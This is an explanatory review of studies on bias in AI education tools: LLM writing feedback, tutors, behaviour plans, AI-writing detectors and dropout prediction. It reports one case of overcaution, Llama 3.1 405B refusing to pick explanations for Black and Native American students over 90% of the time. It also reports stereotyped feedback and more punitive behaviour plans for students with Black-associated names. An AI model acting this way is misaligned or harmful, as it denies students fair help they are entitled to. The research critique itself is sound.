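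The words linked to race and gender also depended on the essay topic. Only 24% to 38% of the top words were the same for both topics, compared with 63% to 72% for learning needs and motivation. Family and leadership are more relevant to a letter about community service than to an essay about Mars. Tan and colleagues say many of the differing words were near-synonyms, but the exact stereotypes probably vary between assignments.

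Word counts also don't measure how much useful criticism a student lost. A student could read "powerful" twice in the feedback and still get the one comment on evidence that the essay needed. To measure the loss, researchers would have to list each essay's main weaknesses and count how many the feedback mentioned under each description.

Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than descriptions. When Tan and colleagues replaced the descriptions with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, names associated with Black students brought out more of the words typical of feedback for Black students. Names that were not White or not male slightly increased the words typical of feedback for unmotivated or learning-disabled students. The writers' real characteristics, which the researchers did not tell the LLMs, also had much smaller effects than the descriptions, often about a tenth as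 large.

### Gender in the prompt and in the essay

An LLM could react to gendered words in a student's essay, such as "mother" or "brother", even when nobody has described the writer. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, took 300 essays with male words and 300 with female words, and swapped those words for their counterparts, such as "he" for "she". In a separate test, they left the essays unchanged and described the writer as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school, or Alex from a mixed school.

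They compared the resulting feedback from six LLMs by converting each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. The distance between two texts with embeddings a and b is

cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Du and colleagues checked whether the distances were larger than random regrouping of the feedback would produce. They also requested feedback twice on 300 unchanged essays, to see how much it varied anyway, and found almost no systematic difference.

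Changing male words to female ones in essays shifted the feedback from all six LLMs by 0.26 to 0.29 standard deviations. Changing female words to male ones had no clear effect. Du and colleagues take this as evidence of a deep-seated gender bias, but the choice of essays could also explain it, because the swap changed the subject of some essays as well as the gender of their characters. Some of the essays with male words were about the Seagoing Cowboys, men who looked after livestock on ships. The swap turned them into "Seagoing Cowgirls", and GPT-4o mini then praised the writer's passion for the Seagoing Cowgirls.

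Describing the writer as John or Emily changed the feedback from some models but not others. The difference between the feedback for John and for Emily was 0.20 standard deviations for GPT-5 mini, 0.62 for GPT-4o mini and 1.19 for Llama 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models showed no difference. The description changed the name, pronoun and type of school together, so any of the three could be responsible.

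A distance also doesn't show which feedback is better. In a smaller sample from GPT-4o mini, Du and colleagues found more phrases that leave the choice to the student, such as "you could explore", in John's feedback than in Emily's. The score was 28.0 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, the student from the mixed school. If a low score is a harm, Alex fared worst, which doesn't fit a simple pattern of bias against girls.

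### Who gets the harder explanation?

In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) tested how difficult LLMs make explanations for 27 kinds of student, described by race, sex, disability, religion, national origin or income. They used nine LLMs, mainly GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B.

In one task, the LLM received explanations of a subject at three or five levels of difficulty and chose the best one for a particular type of student, such as a low-income student. In another, it wrote its own explanation, and the researchers estimated the reading level with three standard formulas. The LLMs could clearly adjust their language, writing at about a seventh-grade level for a child and far above university entry level for an expert.

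The models also adjusted difficulty when given only a demographic fact about a student, but not consistently. When GPT-4o chose from existing news articles, it gave physically disabled and neurodivergent students harder texts than it gave other students. When it wrote the explanations itself, it gave these students easier ones. Weissburg and colleagues count both as bias, because material that is wrongly made harder or easier can harm learning.

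The content of the explanations changed too. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student using apples and oranges, and to a high-income student using international business. It told a Christian student that plumbing is a way to look after the resources God has given us. All the main models often answered Hispanic students in Spanish, although the request was in English. Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose an explanation in over 90% of cases for Black and Native American students, and in under 20% for everyone else. These refusals may be meant to prevent stereotyping, but they leave a student worse off than a slightly unsuitable explanation would.

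Weissburg and colleagues found the most bias by income and disability, and the least by sex and race. That ranking is shaky because of how they calculated the scores. For each kind of student, they used

Z = (student's level − average level in the category) / spread of levels in the category.

The researchers then averaged the absolute values of Z in each category and calculated the gap between the highest and the lowest. Because Z is divided by the spread, a category whose explanations differ by a tenth of a school grade can score as high as one whose explanations differ by three grades. The study therefore shows that the LLMs treated students differently, but its headline scores do not measure the size of the differences.

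*HALF* (2025) applies the same two kinds of score to newer models and suggests that a model's bias can depend on the role it is given. GPT-4.1 showed no gender bias when it chose material as a student, but when it chose as a teacher, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was 1.14. Both GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 showed moderate ethnic bias in the teacher's role.

The quality of an AI tutor's explanation can also depend on its language. In *Investigating Bias* (2025), LLMs solved maths problems in English, German and Arabic, and LLMs then ranked the solutions. They most often ranked the English solution best and generally ranked the Arabic one worst, although Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked the German one worst more often. Even when all three solutions were correct, some ranked lower because they explained less of the reasoning. Part of the gap may come from the LLM judges favouring English.

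### Whole conversations with a tutor

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs tutor some students worse over a whole conversation, rather than in a single reply as with written feedback. It used 907 maths problems and up to 500 each in physics and chemistry, for students in grades 8 and 9.

For each problem, an LLM tutor talked to a simulated student. This was another LLM, Llama 3.1 8B, which had instructions to be unmotivated, make mistakes and often ask for the answer. The tutor also received one fact about the student, which could be any of nine:

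- female or male
- immigrant or native-born
- first language English or another language
- from a low-income, middle-class or high-income family

The simulated student did not receive this fact, so the fact could not directly affect its behavior. The conversation ended when the tutor gave or confirmed the answer, or after ten turns.

Five LLMs served as tutors: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, TutorRL-7B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-5-mini. Another LLM judged whether each tutor turn responded to the student's mistake, gave away the answer, set a useful smaller step, left the student with something specific to do, and softened its corrections. Three people also judged 180 turns, and the LLM's agreement with them ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect.

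Zhao and colleagues then compared pairs of conversations about the same problem, such as one in which the tutor thought the student was an immigrant and one in which it thought the student was native-born. For each problem, they subtracted one score from the other. They ranked the differences by size, ignoring the sign, and added up the ranks of the positive differences (W⁺) and of the negative ones (W⁻). The effect size, called the rank-biserial correlation, is

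r = (W⁺ − W⁻) / (W⁺ + W⁻).

Suppose four problems give differences of +0.1, −0.2, +0.3 and +0.4. Their ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so W⁺ is 1 + 3 + 4 = 8, W⁻ is 2, and r is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If neither student tends to do better, r is near 0. Zhao and colleagues treat an r of 0.10 as large enough to matter. Problems where both conversations score the same add nothing to either sum, so a few problems can produce a large r even if the tutor behaved identically on all the others.

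The largest gap was 0.281, for DeepSeek-R1 in physics, between students whose first language was English and those whose first language was not. This figure averages the absolute value of r over the five points, so it does not show which group was tutored better. The largest of the five values was 0.632, for recognising mistakes. The tutor recognised one group's mistakes less often but gave that group more useful steps and clearer tasks, so it is hard to say which students were tutored better overall.

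In Zhao and colleagues' study, the average gap across all tutors and subjects was 0.120 for first language, 0.102 for income, 0.097 for immigration and 0.084 for gender. They conclude that language and immigration matter more than gender and income, but these figures support this only for language, because the immigration gap was smaller than the income gap.

Chance could account for much of each of the four averages. Because they are averages of absolute values, they would be above zero even for a fair tutor. By a rough calculation, if 100 problems gave different scores, a fair tutor's average would still be about 0.09. GPT-5-mini had only 150 problems each in physics and chemistry, and many of those may have given equal scores.

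The published confidence intervals look wrong. Zhao and colleagues describe them as bootstrap intervals, which come from recalculating r on many random resamples of the problems and should be narrower when there are more problems. But in their tables, the distance from r to either end of the interval is 0.1 plus 0.4 times the size of r, up to a limit of 0.28, whether the tutor had 907 problems or 150. Until someone recalculates the intervals, it is unclear which of the smaller gaps are real.

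### Does training a tutor to teach better make it fairer?

TutorRL-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that its developers trained further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good teaching, such as guiding students without giving away the answer. Comparing the two models shows how this training affected the gaps. The table averages the published figures over the three subjects.

| Gap by | Qwen2.5-7B | TutorRL-7B |
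|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.120 | 0.093 |
| Income | 0.140 | 0.078 |
| Immigration | 0.105 | 0.056 |
| First language | 0.088 | 0.153 |
| **All four** | **0.113** | **0.095** |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the training shifted bias from one form to another rather than removing it. The gap by first language grew in all three subjects. In physics, uneven softening of corrections fell from 0.294 to 0.163, while uneven recognition of mistakes rose from 0.150 to 0.212. In chemistry, however, uneven recognition of mistakes also fell. The total went down slightly, so the training may have helped a little overall. But with only one pair of models and this much chance variation, the safest conclusion is that improving a model's teaching does not automatically make it treat students equally.

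In another test, the tutor received only a name (Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon). The average gap was about 0.07 in maths and chemistry and 0.14 in physics. Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest gaps when the prompt described the student directly, but with names it had the largest gap of any tutor, 0.205 in physics. These results seem to contradict the weak effect of names in the Stanford study, but the test used only one name for each combination of sex and ethnicity, so a reaction to "Wei" may not reflect how the tutor treats Asian boys in general.

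A commercial tutor adds its own instructions to the LLM it runs on, and its owner can replace that LLM at any time. *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models* (Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) examined one tutor running on different LLMs, and Zhao and colleagues cite it as evidence of bias in tutors already in use. Because the audits above found such large differences between LLMs, a school can't assume that earlier results still apply once its tutor's LLM has been replaced.

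### Behaviour plans for Annie, Lakeesha and Kareem

Some teachers use AI to plan how to respond to a disruptive student, and the response can affect whether the student stays in class. Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that reviews technology for children, assessed four AI assistants for teachers and rated them a moderate risk overall. It tested two of them, MagicSchool and Google's Gemini, on behaviour plans.

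Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes a test in which AI tools received the same description of a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively, 50 times with names typical of white Americans and 50 times with names typical of Black Americans. It reports that the plans for students with Black-associated names were more punitive. Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" for Annie and "immediate" responses for Lakeesha. For Kareem, it gave a single line about expectations and replacement behaviours, and did not mention positive reinforcement.

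*Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025) quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media as saying that the plans for students with Black-associated names looked pretty good one at a time. The pattern appeared only when the researchers compared all the plans, which a teacher who asks for a single student's plan cannot do.

Google switched off the shortcut for generating behaviour strategies in Google Classroom while it did more testing. Google and MagicSchool told Chalkbeat that they could not replicate the findings. MagicSchool also said that it warns users about bias, tells them not to enter students' names, and was working with Common Sense Media to improve its bias detection.

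It is hard to judge who is right. LLMs give varying answers to the same request, so a few contrasting plans prove little, and Chalkbeat does not report how often the plans differed or by how much. An immediate response is also not clearly harsher than a calm one, since a teacher can do both. The companies did not find the pattern in their own tests, but they have not published those tests, so their result is no more convincing. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises schools not to use AI for behaviour plans at all, regardless of any racial bias, because such a plan has to draw on several sources of information over a long time and the AI has only a few lines.

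### When does adapting to a student become stereotyping?

Good teachers don't treat all students alike, so a difference in feedback is not enough to show bias. Tan (2026) writes in *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback* that a teacher may reasonably start with encouragement, focus on grammar or address a student's cultural background. The teacher bases this choice on what they know about the individual student, whereas an LLM applies the same pattern to everyone with the same label.

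One way to judge whether a difference in feedback is justified is to consider what the student's label adds to the evidence the tool already has. In the Stanford study, the LLM had the whole essay. An essay's spelling mistakes and the weaknesses in its argument are the same whether or not the writer is an ELL, so the label is a poor reason to comment less on the argument. It might be a good reason to explain a grammar rule more fully, because the essay does not show which rules the student has already learned.

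By the same reasoning, shorter comments in plainer words can make sense for a student with a learning disability who finds long ones hard to read. But the LLMs' feedback also included advice that these students make their own writing shorter and simpler, which changes what they learn to do. A student's race gives a tool almost no information about what an essay needs. A Black student who has written about community service may not want to discuss "young Black leaders", as one comment from GPT-3.5 suggested.

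Adaptation can also go wrong when the label is accurate. Torney gives the example of tools that simplify texts for struggling readers. An easier text can help with one lesson, but a student who gets easier texts all year does not practise reading at grade level, which can hold the student back.

There are good arguments for taking students' identities into account. Weissburg and colleagues cite research linking relatable teachers to students' success, especially for students from marginalised groups. Many educators also believe that students are more engaged when teaching draws on their cultures. Tan and colleagues themselves say that adapting to students may be better than ignoring who they are, if it is done explicitly and someone is accountable for it.

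The disagreement is mostly about what students lose when they get more praise. Tanya Baker, who directs the National Writing Project, an American non-profit, told The Hechinger Report that she worried Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better. Research cited by Tan and colleagues has found that human teachers, too, sometimes over-praise minority students and hold back criticism for fear of seeming racist. Few people would object to more praise if students still got the same criticism. But in the Stanford word lists, praise became more common for Black students while "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" became less common, which makes Baker's worry reasonable.

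Leaving out every label is not neutral either. Tan described the feedback from the request without labels as rather discouraging and focused on corrections, so every student would get that kind of feedback. A teacher who wants comments on reasoning can ask for them directly, without mentioning the student's race or motivation.

AI tools may also infer what a student needs, and the inference may be poor. Zamanifard, Goudarzi and Robb (2026), in *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student-AI Dialogues*, tested whether GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash could infer students' learning preferences from conversations with a chatbot. They compared the models' guesses with questionnaires filled in by 153 undergraduates. On whether students preferred concrete facts or abstract ideas, GPT-4o was right 70% of the time and Gemini 73%. Both were less accurate than always guessing "concrete",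 which would have been right 74.5% of the time.

Both models mostly guessed the common type. GPT-4o identified 11 of the 39 students who preferred abstract ideas, and none of them after the researchers gave it labelled examples. The idea of learning styles is disputed, but models could make the same error with any trait that most students share. A tutor that adapts to such guesses will mainly give unusual students what suits the majority, while appearing to be personalised.

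### What the audits leave open about real classrooms

Teachers rarely tell a chatbot that a student is Black or unmotivated. Tan and colleagues argue, however, that learning platforms often hold records of students' language status, disabilities and past results, and could pass these to an LLM without the teacher typing anything. This is plausible, especially for ELL status and disability, which had some of the larger effects in their study. But none of these audits shows how often commercial tools include such records in their prompts. When a tool doesn't include them, the small effects of names and of writers' real characteristics are probably a better guide to how it treats students than the large effects of explicit descriptions.

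The simulated student in *EduFair-Bench* wrote exactly the same way even when it was presented to the tutor as having a first language other than English. A real student might misread a question, use an unusual phrase or ask what a word means. The benchmark therefore cannot measure how well a tutor responds to these things.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that simulated students also differ from real ones in the mistakes they make, how long they persist and how they ask for help. They used simulated students partly because an experiment designed to bring out biased teaching could harm real ones. Simulation also let them keep the student the same over thousands of conversations, which would be impossible in a school.

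Most of the audits cover only a tutor's first meeting with a student. Weissburg and colleagues point out that a real tutor would gradually collect a student's answers and test results, and might then rely less on the label. It might also start a student at too low a level and then see only easy work, which would seem to confirm that the level was right. Audits of a single reply or a ten-turn conversation cannot show which of these happens.

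The results may also not carry over to the tutors that students use now, because the newest models in these audits date from 2025, many are older, and models can differ from one another. Du and colleagues found that a description of the writer that changed some models' feedback a great deal had no effect on the feedback from others.

None of these studies measured whether students learned less. A student may ignore the praise, or a teacher may add the missing criticism before passing the feedback on. Tan recommends that teachers review the comments first, but The Hechinger Report notes that this loses much of the speed that makes AI feedback attractive. Students who use a chatbot on their own have no teacher to review its feedback.

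## Do AI-writing detectors wrongly accuse some students more than others?

Some AI-writing detectors flag honest work more often from some groups than from others, but the size of the gap, and even its direction, depends on the detector. Two thirds of American teachers used these detectors regularly in 2024, according to a survey cited in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026). Unlike a plagiarism checker, which lets the teacher look up the source the student copied, a detector gives only a score, so an innocent student has nothing specific to refute.

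### How detectors work

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is. An LLM calculates the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and the detector combines these into a measure called perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th one. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2, and if every token had a probability of one in fifty, it would be 50. LLMs mostly produce probable words, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. Some also measure "burstiness", or how much the sentences vary in length and structure.

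Someone writing carefully in a second language may use common words and familiar sentence patterns, which give the text a low perplexity. Mistakes such as a wrong preposition raise the perplexity because they are surprising. A student whose English is plain but correct is therefore probably at more risk of a false accusation than one who makes many errors.

Predictability alone is weak evidence, as Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, explains. An ideal detector would calculate

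likelihood ratio = p(text | AI) / p(text | human),

which is the probability that an AI would write the text divided by the probability that a person would. An LLM might well write "I think school uniforms are a good idea", but so might a 14-year-old, so the ratio is close to 1 and the sentence says little about who wrote it. A detector that uses only predictability ignores the bottom half of the fraction.

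Nobody can calculate the true ratio, but some detectors make comparisons that serve a similar purpose. Fast-DetectGPT compares the words in the text with others that a language model might have chosen in the same places, and Binoculars compares the probabilities from two language models.

Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) describes two kinds. One uses features chosen by people, such as perplexity, and the other is a fine-tuned language model that learns patterns from the examples. Fine-tuned models are usually slightly more accurate, but it is hard to find out why they flagged an essay, and they may do much worse on new topics or on text from a new LLM.

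Trained classifiers may depend on predictability too. Smirnov found that a language model not trained to detect AI text already contained most of the information that a trained detector used to recognise text from unfamiliar LLMs.

### The study that started the argument

The best-known evidence of bias comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL English test and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. According to Anh Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written. They were almost always right about the eighth-graders' essays.

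The two sets of essays differed in more than the writers' first language. TOEFL candidates wrote one set, and 13- and 14-year-olds wrote the other for different assignments. *Another AI Issue for Schools to Know About* (Najarro, 2023), an Education Week article, reported that the TOEFL essays were by Chinese students, so they could not represent second-language writers in general. Any of these differences, or a difference in length, could have contributed to the gap.

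A second experiment by Liang and colleagues, reprinted in the thesis *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), avoids most of this problem because it changed the wording of the same essays. The researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The detectors then wrongly flagged far fewer of these essays, even though an AI had written part of the text. When ChatGPT simplified the words in the eighth-graders' essays, the detectors flagged more of them. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors had flagged also had lower perplexity than the rest.

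This is good evidence that simple vocabulary could trigger the detectors of early 2023. The 61% figure applies to those seven tools and 91 essays, and is a poor guide to how often current detectors will flag international students.

### Larger tests of English language learners

Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*. They ran 16 publicly available detectors on 41,743 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by English language learners (ELLs). They knew each writer's gender, race and economic status.

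Most of the detectors were more likely to flag essays by English language learners (ELLs), but the effect was usually small. Stowe and colleagues counted an effect as meaningful if it was statistically significant and accounted for at least 5% of what their statistical model could predict. Four detectors showed a meaningful effect for ELL status, and all four were more likely to flag ELLs' essays. For economic status, three detectors were more likely to flag essays by better-off students, and two were more likely to flag essays by poorer students.

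That analysis may understate the bias against ELLs. It holds perplexity constant, so it leaves out any extra flags that ELLs get because their writing is predictable, which is the problem Liang and colleagues suspected. The simple gap between the two groups' average scores includes those flags. It was 0.18 for one version of the detector DeTeCtive, which was no better than chance at telling AI essays from human ones, and only 0.001 for Desklib, the most accurate of the 16 detectors. More accurate detectors generally showed less bias across all the groups, though the pattern was only moderately strong.

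Stowe and colleagues also found that seven detectors flagged non-White ELLs significantly more often than other students, while only one did so for White ELLs. These counts are hard to compare because the sample included 9,443 essays by non-White ELLs and only 1,221 by White ELLs, so a gap of the same size was much less likely to be significant for White ELLs.

ETS got a more favourable result with detectors built for its own kind of test. Hao, who works there, reports that two 2024 studies by Jiang, Hao and colleagues used a large set of essays and found that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native speakers. A testing company has fixed essay questions and plenty of real candidates' answers, so it can train a detector on writing that represents the people it will test, whereas a university that buys one detector for every course cannot.

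Even a detector that was fair when it was built will need retraining as new LLMs appear. In Hao's own experiment, detectors trained on essays from most of the earlier GPT models often failed to recognise essays by GPT-5, while one trained on essays from all the models did well. A retrained detector needs a new fairness test, as does an AI tutor that switches to a new LLM.

### When better English makes things worse

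Formal writing by native speakers can also be mistaken for AI text. In Smirnov's tests, a detector based on a language model called ELECTRA flagged 70% of formal essays by native-speaking students at its default cut-off. The rate was 5.5% when Smirnov set the cut-off to catch 90% of AI text of a familiar kind. Essays by non-native speakers were easier to distinguish from AI text. Smirnov concludes that the main bias is against polished prose rather than second-language writers.

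Smirnov's results and those of Liang and colleagues can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. Smirnov found that correcting the grammar of non-native essays made them look more like AI, presumably because it removed surprising mistakes. Liang and colleagues made similar essays look more human by making their vocabulary less ordinary. Errors might make a second-language writer less likely to be flagged, and simple vocabulary more likely, so the overall effect would depend on the writer's level.

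Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested the effect of better English on a much larger scale. They ran 13 open detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native speakers, mostly academic papers and application essays, each in its original form and as corrected by a professional editor. To measure false positives, they used the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use. The table shows the results for six of the detectors.

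| Detector | Method | Originals wrongly flagged | Edited versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Predictability | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Comparison | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | Comparison | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The range from 0% to 100% is partly a result of the method. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the cut-off for all of them. A detector that flags every document at 0.5 might have worked much better with a different cut-off. Stowe and colleagues, by contrast, chose a separate cut-off for each detector.

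The effect of editing is more informative, since the author and the content stayed the same. If non-native English triggered the detectors, editing by a native speaker should have reduced false positives. It did with MAGE, but Fast-DetectGPT flagged more documents after editing. Paying for a proofreader could therefore lower a student's risk of being falsely flagged by one detector and raise it with another.

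The study included no documents by native speakers, so it cannot show whether non-native writers get more false flags than native speakers do. It also left out commercial detectors, which are the ones universities buy. Jeong works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the documents and has an obvious interest in how detectors treat edited work.

### Dialect and autism

In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) tested four open detectors, including Desklib, on a collection of the same name. It contains 208,166 pairs of human and AI texts and covers 41 groups defined by traits such as race, disability, dialect and age. All three researchers work for Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, which has its own detector.

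They report precision and recall, two common measures of accuracy, instead of false positive rates, and the meaning of their numbers is unclear. In one place they say they used only the human texts, and that low recall means a detector mistakes human writing for AI. If so, Desklib wrongly flagged 23% of ELLs' essays and 15% of other students'. But they also say precision measures how reliably a detector identifies AI text, which would be impossible if the test included no AI texts.

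Three of the four detectors had lower recall for African American English than for standard American English, and the fourth had almost the same recall for both. If low recall does mean false flags, speakers of the dialect were at more risk. But these samples were tweets or similarly short texts, on which detectors are unreliable, so they are weak evidence about school essays.

Autistic students have also reported false accusations, and some suspect that their writing seems formulaic. To test this, Chambers and Kelley ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and the rest from general forums with similar kinds of posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. When they cut longer posts to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%.

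The gap was statistically significant but small, at about five extra flags per thousand posts. Perplexity does not explain the gap, because the posts from the autism forums were slightly less predictable on average. The researchers inferred who was autistic from the forum they posted in, and some of the newer posts may have been AI-written. They tested only one detector, which OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2. The study gives a reason to test current detectors on autistic students' essays, but it does not show how those detectors would perform.

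### Commercial detectors and the vendors' replies

Commercial detectors have done much better than most open ones. Kirichenko reports in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) that open detectors mistook up to 78% of human text for AI. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 passages. When they allowed a false positive rate of no more than 0.5%, only one commercial detector could still catch AI text.

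*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) provides the most useful test for international students. It ran two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Applicants wrote at least five essays each, and practically all the essays from the three years before ChatGPT was available must have been written by people. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of the applicants in those years, and Pangram from 0.3%. The study found no evidence of a higher rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test.

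This is strong evidence against anything like the 61% gap, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed. If about half of the 7,462 applicants in the study applied in those three years, GPTZero wrongly flagged only about 30 people, too few for a precise comparison between groups. Applicants to a competitive master's programme also write better English than many students. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its detector, though they analysed the results themselves.

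The low rates also depend on strict settings. Isley and colleagues counted an essay as flagged only if GPTZero labelled it "AI written" with high confidence. When they also counted "mixed" labels and lower-confidence results, the share of essays wrongly flagged rose about tenfold. They also removed headers, essay questions and formatting marks before the test. This changed the label on 2.7% of all essays, mostly from AI to something else. A teacher who uploads a student's file without this cleaning may get more false flags.

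Other tests of GPTZero and Pangram found no false positives. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports none among 200 human texts, and Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found none among 306 summaries of research papers from 2013 to 2015. Samples this small cannot rule out an actual false-positive rate of about 1%, and neither test compared groups of writers.

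Vendors say their detectors are accurate and fair. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, give Pangram's accuracy as 99% and say that a rival, Originality, wrongly flagged 9.24% of human texts. The report is Pangram's own comparison of itself with its competitors.

Turnitin says that its detector has no statistically significant bias against English language learners. According to Chambers and Kelley, Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, which is below its recommended minimum length. This is plausible, since short texts give any detector less text to analyze. But a gap can fail to reach significance because the sample is small, and many school assignments are shorter than 300 words.

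Independent evidence on Turnitin's AI detector would be especially valuable. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) reports that more than 16,000 institutions already used Turnitin's plagiarism software when the company added AI detection in April 2023. None of the independent tests described here included Turnitin's detector, so a university that uses it cannot assume that the results for GPTZero or Pangram apply.

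### Students who use AI to correct their English

A detector can correctly identify AI-edited wording and still lead to an unfair accusation. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of the same 306 summaries from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions and GPTZero flagged 38%, although researchers had written the originals and done all the work described in them. The instructions allowed rewriting, so a simple grammar check might trigger fewer flags.

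Students who are still learning English have the most reason to use AI this way. In the 2025 applications that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. The programme prohibited AI, and most of those flags were probably correct.

At a university that allows AI for language correction, the same flags could lead to accusations against students who had followed the rules. International students would face more of these accusations even if the detector never mistook purely human writing for AI. A detector's false positive rate on essays written without AI does not measure this risk.

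### How many flags are wrong?

Vanderbilt University in the United States put about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year. Turnitin gave its false positive rate as about 1%, so Vanderbilt calculated that the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 papers, as Do reports. That figure assumes that none of the papers contained AI text. If 12% did, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 660 of the remaining 66,000.

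False-positive rates are measured per paper, and most students hand in several. If each honest paper had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, a student who submitted ten would have a 9.6% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The errors will not be independent, because a student whose style triggers the detector once is likely to trigger it again. Fewer students would therefore get false flags, but some would get several, and a teacher might take the repetition as proof of AI use.

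The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many students cheat. If c is the share of papers with prohibited AI text, f the false positive rate and d the share of AI papers that the detector catches, then

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − c) / [f(1 − c) + dc].

The table uses 75,000 papers, a false positive rate of 1% and an assumed catch rate of 80%.

| Papers with AI text | Honest papers flagged | AI papers flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
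|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 743 | 600 | 55% |
| 3% | 728 | 1,800 | 29% |
| 12% | 660 | 7,200 | 8% |
| 50% | 375 | 30,000 | 1% |

In a survey of UK undergraduates cited in Do, the share who put AI text straight into their work rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026. If the share of papers containing such text was roughly the same in each year, the proportion of flags that are wrong would have fallen from 29% to 8% with no improvement in the detector. An honest student's chance of being falsely flagged would still be 1%, even though a teacher might conclude that the detector had become much safer to trust.

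The problem is worse when false positive rates differ between groups. Suppose 12% of papers in every group contain AI text, but the false positive rate is 5% for second-language writers and 1% for everyone else. Then 31% of the flags on second-language writers' papers would be wrong, compared with 8% of the flags on other students' papers. A teacher who treated all flags alike would accuse second-language writers on much weaker evidence.

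### Switching detectors off

Vanderbilt switched off Turnitin's detector after deciding it was too unreliable, and several other American universities also stepped back from automated detection around that time, according to Do, who runs an education technology company. Do argues that a detector's score can justify a closer look but is never enough to decide a case.

Hao argues that one small study does not justify banning detectors, just as car accidents lead to safety rules rather than a ban on cars. The comparison is reasonable for a testing company that knows its detector's error rates and can check a flag against a record of the candidate's typing, but less convincing for a teacher who has only a detector score and a finished essay.

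Without a detector, teachers will still suspect some students, and people are not good at recognizing AI writing either. Isley and colleagues gave five admissions officers a set of essays, half of which GPTZero had labelled as AI-written. GPTZero had labelled as human about a third of the essays that the officers thought were probably AI. In the study by Stowe and colleagues, three expert annotators did no better than chance. They showed no significant bias against any group, but with so few annotators and essays, the study could have detected only a large bias.

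Some unequal accusations may come from people rather than software. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this at twice the rate of white and Latino teenagers. Yet the open detectors that Stowe and colleagues tested were generally less likely to flag Black students' essays than other students'. Teachers may have been quicker to suspect Black students or to act on a flag, or their schools may have used different detectors. The survey relied on the teenagers' own accounts, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

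## Do systems that predict, monitor or listen to students fail some groups more often?

Some AI tools assess students using their records, faces or voices instead of their written work. Researchers have found unequal errors between groups in all three kinds of system, though they know much more about prediction than about speech.

### How past records become a risk score

A dropout model looks for patterns in the records of former students whose outcomes are known. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, launched in 2012, is one of the best-documented examples. Its developers collected more than 40 facts about each student in five earlier cohorts, including test scores, absences, suspensions, race, family income and school size. They also recorded whether each student graduated on time.

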